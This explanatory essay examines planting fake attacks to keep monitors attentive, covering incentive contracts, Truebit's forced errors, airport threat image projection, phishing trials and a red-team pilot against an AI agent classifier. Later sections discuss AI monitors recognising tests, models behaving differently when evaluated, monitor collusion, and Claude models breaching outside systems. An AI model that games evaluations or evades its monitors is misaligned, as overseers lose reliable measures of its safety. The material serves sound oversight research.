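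In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others she pays him only if he gives the all-clear. Bob knows about the arrangement but not which nights she takes money, so he has to count it to find out which report will earn his wage.

Some employers already run similar tests. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in, and airports show screeners fake images of bombs.

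### How much to pay

Suppose that counting costs Bob effort worth 1, and that Ann leaves the till alone on a share *m* of nights. She pays *a* for a correct all-clear, *b* for a correct alarm and nothing for a wrong report. If counting always reveals the truth, Bob's average gain per night is as follows:

| What Bob does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Counts and reports truthfully | *ma* + (1 − *m*)*b* − 1 |
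| Gives the all-clear without counting | *ma* |
| Reports a mismatch without counting | (1 − *m*)*b* |

Counting beats a blind all-clear if (1 − *m*)*b* is more than 1, and beats a blind alarm if *ma* is more than 1. The break-even payments are therefore

*a* = 1/*m* and *b* = 1/(1 − *m*)

At these payments, counting earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Either guess also earns 1, so Bob has no reason to prefer counting. If Ann multiplies both payments by a number *k* above 1, counting earns 2*k* − 1 and guessing earns *k*, so counting is better by *k* − 1.

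For example, Ann might take money on one night in 100, so *m* is 0.99, and Bob might value the effort of counting at $10. The break-even payments are then $10.10 for a correct all-clear and $1,000 for a correct alarm. If Ann raises both by 10 per cent, to $11.11 and $1,100, Bob gains an average of $12 a night by counting and $11 by guessing.

Ann now pays Bob an average of $22 a night for $10 worth of effort. She can halve this by deducting $11 every night whatever he reports, which does not affect his choice. Bob would then gain an average of $1 a night by counting and nothing by guessing, but he would owe her $11 after each wrong report.

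Real monitors make mistakes even when they look. If a careful check has a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*, the same calculation multiplies both break-even payments by 1/(*d* − *f*). For a monitor that catches 80 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of harmless cases, both payments rise by about 27 per cent. They become very large if looking barely helps the monitor tell attacks from harmless cases.

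### Rare plants need large payments

The payment for a correct alarm grows quickly as planted cases become rarer:

| Share of nights with a plant | Correct all-clear | Correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $20 | $20 |
| 1 in 10 | $11.11 | $100 |
| 1 in 100 | $10.10 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10.00 | $100,000 |

If Ann can pay at most $500 for an alarm, she has to plant a mismatch on at least one night in 50. The calculation also assumes that Bob cares only about his average pay, but most people would dislike waiting months for most of their income. Rahman notes that the payments can represent the value of a continuing relationship. For example, if Bob misses a plant, he might lose a job worth $1,000 more to him than his next-best option.

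Planting attacks can still allow far smaller penalties than waiting for real ones. In an earlier example, a defender who gained $10,000 a year from neglect had to face a $10 million penalty because breaches were so rare. If the employer planted one attack a year that a careless defender would certainly miss, a $10,000 penalty would be enough to offset the gain from neglect.

### Leaks and collusion

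The contract fails if Bob learns which nights Ann has chosen. He can then earn 2*k* without counting, which is always more than the 2*k* − 1 he would get by counting, so paying him more does not help. Higher pay can compensate if he learns about only some of the plants. If a friend told him about half of them, he could report a mismatch on those nights and an all-clear on the rest without counting, earning 1.5*k*. Ann would have to roughly double the break-even payments to keep him counting. If he heard about nine plants in ten, she would have to pay about ten times as much.

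Rahman's main example has a monitor called Robinson and a worker called Friday. The employer usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to rest, and pays Robinson for correctly reporting whether Friday worked or rested. If Friday tells Robinson his instructions, Robinson can give the right answer without looking. Friday can then also rest when told to work, because Robinson will report that he worked.

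Rahman acknowledges that the contract does not prevent such collusion. A modified version removes Friday's reason to tell Robinson the truth, but Robinson could still buy the information. Rahman suggests that adding a second worker would allow a contract that resists collusion.

As long as the monitor can't tell which attacks are planted, plants can deter it from staying silent about attacks it finds, even if it wants real ones to succeed. Suppose that one case in 100 contains a plant, one in 10,000 contains a real attack, and the two look alike. Any attack the monitor finds is then 100 times as likely to be a plant as a real attack. At the break-even payments, staying silent is worthwhile only if a real attack's success is worth about 10,000 times the effort of a check to the monitor. An attacker who offers a bribe removes this protection, because the monitor then knows that the attack is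 real.

Ann could cheat too. When Bob correctly reports that money is missing, she could save $1,100 by denying that she took it. The contract assumes she can't. She could make her promise credible by writing down the chosen nights in advance and leaving the list in a sealed envelope with someone Bob trusts.

### When the alarm is real

Suppose a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann has taken nothing. If Bob reports the mismatch, he loses the $11.11 he would have earned for an all-clear, even though reporting it is his job.

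Bob may report it anyway if he cannot tell the waiter's thefts from Ann's. Even if half of all mismatches were real thefts, reporting one would earn him $550 on average, and staying silent would earn him less than $6. But if Ann always takes a $50 note and the waiter takes coins, Bob will report Ann's thefts and keep quiet about the waiter's.

Ann therefore needs to investigate an alarm before deciding what to pay. If she confirms a real theft, she should pay Bob more than he would have earned by staying silent. Paying him the full $1,100 would be risky, because he could take $20 from the till himself and report it. She would have to find out whether money was missing and who took it.

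This problem does not arise in Rahman's equilibrium, because Friday's own pay keeps him from resting without permission. Let *σ* be the probability that Robinson monitors him, and suppose Friday needs a payment of 1 to make up for the effort of working. The employer pays him 1/*σ* when Robinson monitors him and confirms that he worked as instructed. Working then earns him 1 on average, which is just enough, and a slightly larger payment makes working strictly better. Friday therefore rests only when the employer tells him to, so Robinson never has any unplanned misconduct to report.

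The waiters' pay could depend on Bob's reports in the same way. But a company cannot set the pay of outside hackers, and pay has no effect on accidents. A security monitor will encounter attacks that nobody planted, so someone has to investigate its alarms.

### Forced errors in Truebit

The Truebit protocol uses planted errors to get strangers to check one another's computations. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain without a central authority). Repeating a long calculation on all of them would be wasteful, so Truebit pays one participant, the solver, to do it and pays others, the verifiers, to look for mistakes.

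A 2015 paper that Truebit credits as the groundwork for this approach argued that computers in such a network may have no reason to check each other's work, a problem called the *verifier's dilemma*. As in the inspection game, if checks deter all cheating, verifiers have no reason to keep checking.

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, considered paying people to check answers, which does not ensure that they check properly, and rewarding them for finding errors, which attracts nobody who expects the answers to be right. Their solution offers the reward and forces the solver to submit a wrong answer in about one task in 1,000.

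The solver prepares a right and a wrong answer and publishes a digital fingerprint of each, which fixes the answers without revealing them. A random number then determines which one the solver must submit, and a wrong answer submitted this way is called a forced error. The number combines a secret that the solver committed to earlier with data that the network produces later, so the solver cannot predict a forced error and verifiers cannot recognise one. A verifier who challenges a forced error wins a jackpot. The solver then reveals the right answer, so the customer still gets a correct result.

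If checking a task costs $1, the jackpot must be at least $1,000, the same as Rahman's payment for a correct alarm when *m* is 0.999. Truebit pays nothing for a correct all-clear. It discourages blind alarms instead by requiring verifiers to put down a deposit, which they lose if they challenge a correct answer.

Truebit investigates alarms about unforced errors before it pays. The solver and the verifier narrow their disagreement to the first step of the calculation on which they differ, and the Ethereum network recalculates that step. If each round halves the range, a million steps require about 20 rounds. If the solver was wrong, the verifiers receive at most half of the solver's deposit, so a solver who deliberately made a mistake and then challenged it under another name would lose money.

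Solvers also have a reason to keep forced errors secret, because they can win the jackpot by challenging those errors themselves, and anyone they tell may claim a share. But a solver who wants a false answer accepted could publish the secret number to prove that no error was forced. Verifiers would then expect no jackpot and might not check. A later amendment gives half of the solver's deposit to whoever reports such a leak, destroys the other half and assigns the task to a new solver.

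The jackpot creates another weakness because the total payout halves with each additional challenge, a rule meant to stop one verifier from posing as many. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (Teutsch, Mäkelä and Bakshi, 2019) describes how an attacker could exploit this by announcing a plan to challenge every forced error of a certain kind about 100 times. Honest verifiers who believed the threat would expect almost no reward, so they would ignore those tasks and miss any false answers the attacker submitted.

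Checking was also expensive. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that customers would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the calculation, partly because people dislike irregular rewards.

### What became of the design

By 2019 the Truebit team was planning to replace the jackpot fund with newly created tokens. Teutsch and colleagues feared a "jackpot spiral", in which a fall in the fund's value would leave it too small to secure some tasks. Applications that relied on those tasks would fail, which would lower the value further. The team also proposed choosing verifiers at random and splitting the reward equally among the solver and verifiers when nobody disputed the answer.

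Truebit now calls the Ethereum version "first-generation". Truebit's *Don't just trust, verify* encourages users to move to a newer product that produces time-stamped records of the code that ran. Truebit's current introduction to the Ethereum version describes the dispute procedure but does not mention forced errors. It is unclear whether forced errors were ever used live, so the case for them is still mainly theoretical.

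In January 2026 an attacker took about $26.6 million from Truebit, and its token lost 99.9 per cent of its value, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026). The attacker used an arithmetic flaw in the code that sold the tokens to buy them for nothing, according to CPO Magazine, so the theft is not evidence about forced errors.

Other researchers have continued to work on the verifier's dilemma. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, study systems that process transactions outside a blockchain and accept the results unless someone objects. If a check costs *C*, a catch earns *R* and an undetected fraud costs the checker *L*, constant checking is worthwhile only if the share of false claims is above

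*C*/(*R* + *L*)

Fraudsters will stop submitting false claims to someone who always checks, but the system's designer could keep planting them. In one of the paper's examples, *C* is $1, *R* is $1 million and *L* is $100,000, so one planted claim in about 1.1 million would be enough to give the monitor a reason to check. The rate can be this low only because so much money is at stake in each claim.

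Planted errors also cause delays. Mamageishvili and Felten instead propose that checkers should sometimes have to publish their results, and that they should have to do the whole calculation to learn whether they must publish. Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes asking randomly chosen checkers for two numbers they can know only if they have processed the transactions. In Lee's model, tests in fewer than 1 per cent of periods and penalties below $1,000 can keep every checker attentive.

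*SEDULity* (2025) applies a similar idea to checking the training of machine-learning models. The participant who trains the model hides a flag in each stage, and verifiers have to repeat the work to find it. They earn extra for reporting the correct flag and face a penalty for reporting a wrong one.

These methods suit calculations that a checker can repeat exactly. A security monitor could prove that it had opened a log, but would find it harder to prove that it had considered whether the activity was dangerous. Planted attacks test that judgement more directly.

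### How could an employer pay an AI monitor?

During training, the nearest equivalent of pay is reward, a score that makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. An AI monitor loses reward by looking if its developer penalises long reasoning to save computing time. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, careful reading loses 0.02 and one case in 100 contains an attack. Careful reading then earns 0.98 on average and a blind all-clear earns 0.99, so training would favour the all-clear. With Rahman's break-even payments, careful reading would earn 1.98 and guessing would earn 1.

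Large, rare rewards would make training erratic. If one case in 100 contains a planted attack, a batch of 100 cases has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A developer can avoid this by planting attacks in half of the training cases and giving a reward of 2 for either correct answer, although the monitor may then have to adjust to attacks being much rarer in use.

The developer's record of which cases contain attacks must also be accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) analyses how a grader's mistakes affect training rewards. If the grader accepts a share *x* of wrong answers and rejects a share *y* of right ones, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is multiplied by 1 − *x* − *y*. With both error rates at 10 per cent, right answers still earn more on average, but the difference is only 80 per cent as large as it would be with no grading errors.

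This formula assumes that the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. A real attack in the training data breaks that assumption, because a grader that treats every unplanted case as harmless will always penalise a correct alarm about it. If real attacks look different from planted ones, training could teach the monitor to ignore the real ones. Developers therefore have the same reason as Ann to investigate alarms before rewarding or penalising them.

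After training, an employer can still use planted attacks to decide which monitor to keep. A monitor that examined only half of its cases would have about a 3 per cent chance of catching five plants in a row. This selection works without a jackpot, and without the model wanting anything. But it can also favour a model that is good at recognising plants, just as the restaurant contract would reward Bob for learning Ann's habits.

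Reputation alone may be a poor incentive for the company that supplies the monitor when there is nothing to catch. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) models a monitor who is rewarded for detecting misconduct but must work to stay skilled. While the monitor's reputation is high, nobody misbehaves, so the monitor gains nothing from this work and lets the skill decay. In an extension of the model, long-serving monitors who have caught nothing start to accept bribes. The model does not include planted attacks, but they could give a supplier a reason to stay skilled while its reputation is good.

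An employer could also promise the AI system itself some benefit for accurate reports, if the system wanted it. The system might not believe the promise, since it would know that the employer regularly stages fake attacks. The employer could be open about staging them and give an outside party a list of the fake attacks in advance, so that the system could check afterwards that the employer had scored its reports honestly.

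## Do planted attacks improve and measure real performance?

Employers plant attacks to make monitors better at finding real ones and to learn how good the monitors are. A planted attack can achieve one of these goals without the other. Fake bombs that are easy to spot might keep airport screeners alert, but nearly all the screeners would get a perfect score. A hard exam might rank screeners accurately without improving their work.

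### Planted targets in laboratory searches

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so planting extra ones might help by making targets seem more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which reports four experiments, mainly on students. Everyone searched one set of ordinary displays and another set with 50 planted displays, each containing a target, mixed in at random. After each planted display, a red circle marked the target. Only the ordinary displays counted towards the results.

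In the first experiment, 102 people looked for a T among L-like shapes. A tenth of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. People found more of these Ts when the set also included displays with planted Ts, and the average gain was about 0.57 times the standard deviation of individual gains. About half of the participants saw the extra displays in a single block instead, with a T in half of them, and improved about as much. Becker and colleagues prefer to scatter the planted Ts because an employer can then track a searcher's performance through the day.

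The second experiment matters more because an employer rarely knows what the next attack will look like. Its 160 participants looked for either a T or an O, and each letter appeared in a tenth of the 150 ordinary displays. The researchers varied how many of the planted displays contained each letter.

| Share of plants containing the letter | Gain in detecting that letter (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
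| 0% | −0.16 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

People who saw only planted Ts became no better at finding Os.

The third experiment used an eye tracker to find out why. Thirty-two people searched larger displays, and 80 per cent of the plants contained the same letter. Detection rose from 68.0 per cent without plants to 75.6 per cent with them. The share of targets that people missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8 to 12.5 per cent, but the share they looked at and failed to recognise stayed about the same. When a display contained no target, people looked first at shapes resembling the commonly planted letter. They examined about 17 of the 24 shapes with or without plants, so the plants seem to have changed where people looked first more than how long they kept looking. In the other three experiments, people took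 slightly longer to decide that nothing was there, so a more thorough search may explain part of the gain.

In the fourth experiment, 81 people did the same task with smaller displays, and about half of them received no feedback on the plants. Overall detection rose from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent. Detection of the commonly planted letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent, and detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, which could be chance. People without feedback improved as much on the common letter as people with feedback, but did not improve on the other letter. Plants therefore seem to help mainly by making a particular target appear common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because without it a plant that the searcher misses cannot have this effect.

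These improvements are real, on a problem that most remedies have failed to fix, but they required many planted targets. The share of displays with a target rose from 10 to 25 per cent in the first experiment and from 20 to 40 per cent in the others. Airports add fictional weapons to only 1 to 4 per cent of bags. That is far above the rate of real bombs, but about the rate most laboratory studies use when they make targets rare, a condition in which people miss many of them.

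### Planted tumours instead of a second reader

The letters in these experiments were easy to recognise once someone looked at them, and false alarms stayed at about 2 per cent or less, but tumours are harder to recognise. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked whether one reader with planted tumours could do better than this system for the same amount of work. Dropping the second reader halves the number of images each reader must check, and Chen and Howe filled the time saved with planted images, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 per cent. They told the readers about the planted images because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

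Chen and Howe ran two experiments, each with 34 people, mostly students. In the first, people searched noisy images for a faint T. In the second, they looked for fuzzy discs, which stood for malignant tumours, and had to ignore sharp-edged discs, which stood for benign ones. Readers who were shown planted targets probably found more of the fuzzy discs (odds of about 9 to 1), but their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 per cent. They were no better than the double readers at telling targets from harmless images. The results with the letter T were a little more favourable, with odds of about 3 to 1 that sensitivity had improved. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

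The experiment compared plants with double reading. It suggests that plants are no better than a second reader, which does not mean they achieve nothing. It also suggests that where targets look like harmless items, plants mostly make people more willing to raise an alarm. The experiment was small, with only seven pairs of first readers in each version.

A security analyst's work is probably closer to the fuzzy discs than to the letters, because so many harmless events look like attacks. Suppose planted attacks lead an analyst to lower the criterion, so that detection rises from 70 to 90 per cent and the false-positive rate from 2 to 10 per cent. If 10 cases in 10,000 are attacks, the analyst catches two more attacks and raises about 800 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 400 times as much harm as a false alarm.

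### Fictional weapons in real luggage

The largest planting programme is at airports. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the image again with the item removed. Otherwise, staff search the bag. European rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few of the fictional items, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

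Little public evidence shows that the system improves the detection of real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at those without it, but airports that adopt it may also differ in other ways, such as training. The paper also reports that screeners said the system made the work more engaging. In the United States the performance data are secret.

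Screeners complain that the images can look fake. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017), a two-year study of an Italian airport, found that some screeners recognised fictional items for this reason. It also described how tensions between the organisations working there could increase staff resistance to the system.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger interviewed nine screeners who worked elsewhere in Europe. Five said that the system sometimes put weapons in impossible positions, such as a bomb passing through the solid heel of a shoe. Four complained of scenes that no terrorist would arrange, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Another 51 screeners then rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged 24 per cent to contain a visible flaw, 26 per cent to show an unrealistic scene,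 and 34 per cent to have at least one of these problems. The problems affected 65 per cent of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with it in a bag.

These flaws could inflate the scores, but probably not by much. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) asked 83 other screeners to look for weapons in the same 600 images. Weapons that passed through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener notices the flaw only after noticing the weapon. Screeners found weapons that lay at an odd angle to everything around them about 6.5 percentage points more often. About one image in six had that flaw, so removing it would raise the overall miss rate by 6.5/6, or about 1.1 points, from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

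Easy bags distort the scores much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded images of simple, uncluttered bags, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so a screener's score on random bags doesn't adequately measure how well they screen the bags that matter most.

### How many plants does a fair score need?

A screener's score also depends on luck, because some fictional weapons are harder to find than others. The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences in skill. If each person sees *n* plants,

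reliability = *n*/(*n* + *m*)

where *m* is the chance variance in the result of a single plant, divided by the variance in skill between people. If everyone is about equally good, *m* is large and it takes many plants to tell people apart.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) used an equivalent formula to analyse about 1.2 million fictional weapons shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. *m* was about 40 in the first half-year and had doubled by the last.

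| Reliability | Plants needed per screener, first half-year | Plants needed per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. The average screener saw 345 planted attacks in half a year. By the last half-year, more than 80 per cent of screeners had seen too few for a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9.

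As the average detection rate rose towards and past 90 per cent, screeners' scores bunched together near the top and became less informative. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the pictures, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest items when the average approaches 90 per cent.

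An earlier study, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), found cabin-baggage scores unfit for judging individuals. The correlation between 333 screeners' scores on odd and even days over seven months was only 0.33, and nearly everyone scored very highly. Screeners also differed greatly in how often they raised an alarm when the machine had inserted no threat image, from 0 to 19 per cent of bags. Some of those alarms may have been about real prohibited items, but a screener who raises alarms more readily also scores higher without being any better at telling threats from harmless items.

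Airports can avoid this problem when screening checked luggage. The screeners never see the passengers, so the system can show complete images of bags that do not exist, including harmless ones, and count false alarms as well as misses. In Hofer and Schwaninger's data on 74 such screeners, who were also shown harder images, scores from odd and even days correlated at 0.70 after one month.

### Do the scores predict real detection?

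A reliable score may still not measure how well a screener finds real items, so Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 per cent of these items. Screeners whose scores on fictional weapons were one standard deviation above average had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding an item, equivalent to finding about 85 per cent of items rather than 79 per cent.

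So the scores help to identify the better screeners, although an earlier comparison by Mitroff and others found a correlation of 0.31 between scores on fictional weapons and results in covert tests in one set of data, and none in another. The scores also overstate how many weapons screeners would find, since detection was higher for fictional weapons than in the covert tests. An airport can use them to decide who needs training, but a score of 90 per cent does not mean that 90 per cent of bombs would be stopped. Covert tests also use planted weapons, and there are too few real attacks to check their results against.

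### Simulated phishing

Many companies send their employees fake phishing messages, which imitate emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link. Anyone who clicks sees a page explaining the mistake, so the test is supposed to teach as well as measure.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month randomised trial of phishing training among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. Every employee received one fake phishing message a month. Four groups saw different kinds of training when they clicked, from a page of general tips to interactive questions about the message that had fooled them. A control group saw only a "page not found" error.

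Training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over the ten different messages, about 138 in every 1,000 untrained employees clicked, so training would have prevented about 17 of those clicks. An attacker often needs only one. The choice of message mattered far more:

| Subject of the message | Clicked, no training | Clicked, the four training groups |
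|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

If a company sent the vacation message in January and the password message in December, its click rate would fall from about 31 to 2 per cent, and it could easily credit its training. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that such programmes need a control group. So does any test in which a monitor's score on planted attacks improves over time, unless the attacks have stayed equally difficult.

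In a typical month, only the 10 per cent or so of employees who clicked received training. Many of the others were also vulnerable, since 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once over the eight months. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter. Those who completed the interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later message, although they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who completed the static pages were more likely to click.

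This is strong evidence against giving a brief lesson after each failure, at least in the form companies commonly buy. The control group received the same fake messages, so this doesn't count strongly against planting them. The hospital had also promised that the results would not affect anyone's job, so the study doesn't test the incentive argument for planting.

In an earlier trial by Lain and others, people who received training did no better than people who received only an email warning of consequences for failing again. Being reminded that attacks happen may matter more than the instruction. That would fit Becker and colleagues' finding that planted targets work mainly by changing how common targets seem.

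The click rates are also an imperfect measure of the hospital's real risk. Its staff had to let the fake messages through the email filter, which might have stopped similar real ones. Microsoft's software also opened some of the links automatically, and the researchers had to remove those clicks from the data.

### Synthetic attacks on an AI classifier

Planted attacks can improve an ordinary classifier by showing its developers what it misses, but only if someone then changes it. The classifier does not become more sensitive just because attacks seem common.

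In 2026, Anthropic tried this in a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories, records of the steps an AI agent took while working on software. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Claude Code's classifier then judged them.

Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the context of an action, such as whether a code repository is public or private. Uploading code to a company's private repository is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one may be a leak. Apollo then tested the new version on a *held-out set* of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

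The held-out set matters because a developer can fix the examples it has been shown without fixing the underlying weakness. Suppose the classifier missed 12 of 100 attacks and Anthropic added a rule against each of those 12. The classifier would then catch all 100 but might still miss 12 per cent of new attacks. On the held-out set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore carried over to new attacks, although Apollo designed both sets, and attacks designed by someone else might differ more.

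Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. If the classifier had also missed 12 per cent of the held-out attacks before the change, it would still have missed 6 per cent afterwards and newly missed about 1.8 per cent, for a total of nearly 8 per cent. Anthropic gave no false-positive figures from before and after the change, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from telling attacks from harmless requests more accurately and how much from blocking more.

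Anthropic warns that 7 per cent is not the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. A miss rate is an average over kinds of attack, so it changes with the mixture. Suppose a classifier misses 2 per cent of blatant attacks and 20 per cent of subtle ones:

| Mixture | Blatant attacks | Subtle attacks | Miss rate |
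|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 75% | 25% | 6.5% |
| Real | 25% | 75% | 15.5% |
| Real, if most are blatant | 95% | 5% | 2.9% |

The rate in real use could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for planted attacks. The choice of cases can matter. Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of real overeager actions in an earlier test, and 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study of paid testers. To estimate a rate for real use, Anthropic would need to know how common each kind of dangerous action is there, which is hard to learn when some go unnoticed.

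### When the monitor recognises the test

A score on plants is misleading if the monitor can tell which cases are plants. Let *r* be the share of plants that it recognises and always flags, and *d* its detection rate for the others. Then

score = *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*

If real attacks are as hard to detect as the unrecognised plants, a score of 90 per cent could mean any of the following:

| Share of plants recognised | Detection rate for real attacks |
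|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 20% | 88% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

Recognising a few of the planted attacks does not distort a monitor's score much. Even if screeners had caught every weapon lying at an odd angle only because of the angle, their 88 per cent score would imply a detection rate of about 86 per cent for the rest. But once a monitor recognises most of the plants, the score is almost no guide to performance against real attacks.

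People may change their behaviour because they know they are being evaluated, even if they don't recognise a particular plant. Plants can also be useful without being recognisable. In Becker and colleagues' fourth experiment, half of the participants saw plants that looked exactly like ordinary displays and came without feedback, and they still found more of the commonly planted letter.

Immediate feedback can also lead screeners to dismiss real threats. When a screener raises an alarm and the machine reports that the item was not fictional, the item must be either harmless or a real threat. Real bombs are so rare that the screener may assume the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues warn of this and recommend frequent covert tests so that screeners keep expecting real items. An employer could also delay the feedback until someone has searched the bag.

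AI models can often tell that they are being tested, and some behave differently when they notice. A monitor might therefore read planted cases more carefully than real ones, either to score well or because training rewarded it for doing so. Inserting attacks into real trajectories, as Apollo did, removes many of the clues that a wholly invented case would contain. The insertion may still be noticeable, for example if an agent that has spent an hour fixing a web page suddenly copies the customer database.

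Mistaking a real situation for a test can be just as serious as the opposite mistake. The Claude models that broke into outside organisations' real systems had instructions describing a test. A monitor that has seen thousands of staged attacks might take a real one for another exercise. This does no harm if the monitor flags exercises as readily as anything else, so training should never reward it for treating a suspected planted attack differently.

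Employers can test whether plants are recognizable by asking judges, either people or another model, to pick them out from a mixture of planted and ordinary alarms. If the judges do no better than chance, the plants are probably not obvious. But the monitor may notice clues that the judges miss, and the judges may not know what a real attack looks like. Riz à Porta and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their screeners, who had rarely if ever seen a real bomb in a bag.

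## How should a detector be tested and scored?

A detector's test results can be scored by accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right. But when attacks are rare, accuracy can rank a useful detector below one that never raises an alarm.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day from March to May, Finley had used weather maps to decide whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured a tornado in the coming hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

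| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6 per cent of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time.

Yet Finley's forecasts were informative. They warned of 55 per cent of the tornadoes and gave false alarms in only 2.6 per cent of the other cases. Suppose a missed tornado does *M* times as much harm as a false alarm. Finley's 72 false alarms and 23 missed tornadoes then add up to 72 + 23*M* units of harm, while never giving a warning would miss all 51 tornadoes, for a total of 51*M*. Finley's forecasts are therefore better if *M* is above 72/28, or about 2.6, provided that people can act on a warning. Measuring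 accuracy gives both mistakes equal weight, which sets *M* at 1.

Within six months, three writers had proposed other scores. Gilbert ignored the correct "no tornado" forecasts and subtracted the hits Finley could have expected by luck, which gave a score of 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false-positive rate from the detection rate, which gave 0.52. Someone who never forecasts a tornado gets zero on both scores. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle's score was 0.14. Murphy notes that later researchers rediscovered these measures and that forecasters still use them. The same forecasts can score from 0.14 to 0.97 depending on the formula, so readers need to know the formula to interpret a score.

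*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives the same warning about the accuracy of programs that predict risky behaviour by AI agents.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

An employer who distrusts accuracy may instead look only at the occasions when something went wrong, but this rewards constant alarm. A seismologist judged only after earthquakes would get the best record by predicting one every day. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how the public judges experts in this way. After an earthquake killed 309 people around L'Aquila in Italy in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

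Lerch and colleagues showed the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. Another always forecast the long-run average. A third knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 standard deviations to it.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
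|---|---|---|
| Reports the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Always exaggerates | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The forecaster who exaggerates does by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that an exaggerated forecast does the forecaster no harm if nothing happens, because nobody then checks it. This advantage on extreme cases is strongest when events are hard to predict. When enough of the outcome was predictable, the honest forecaster did best on the extreme cases too.

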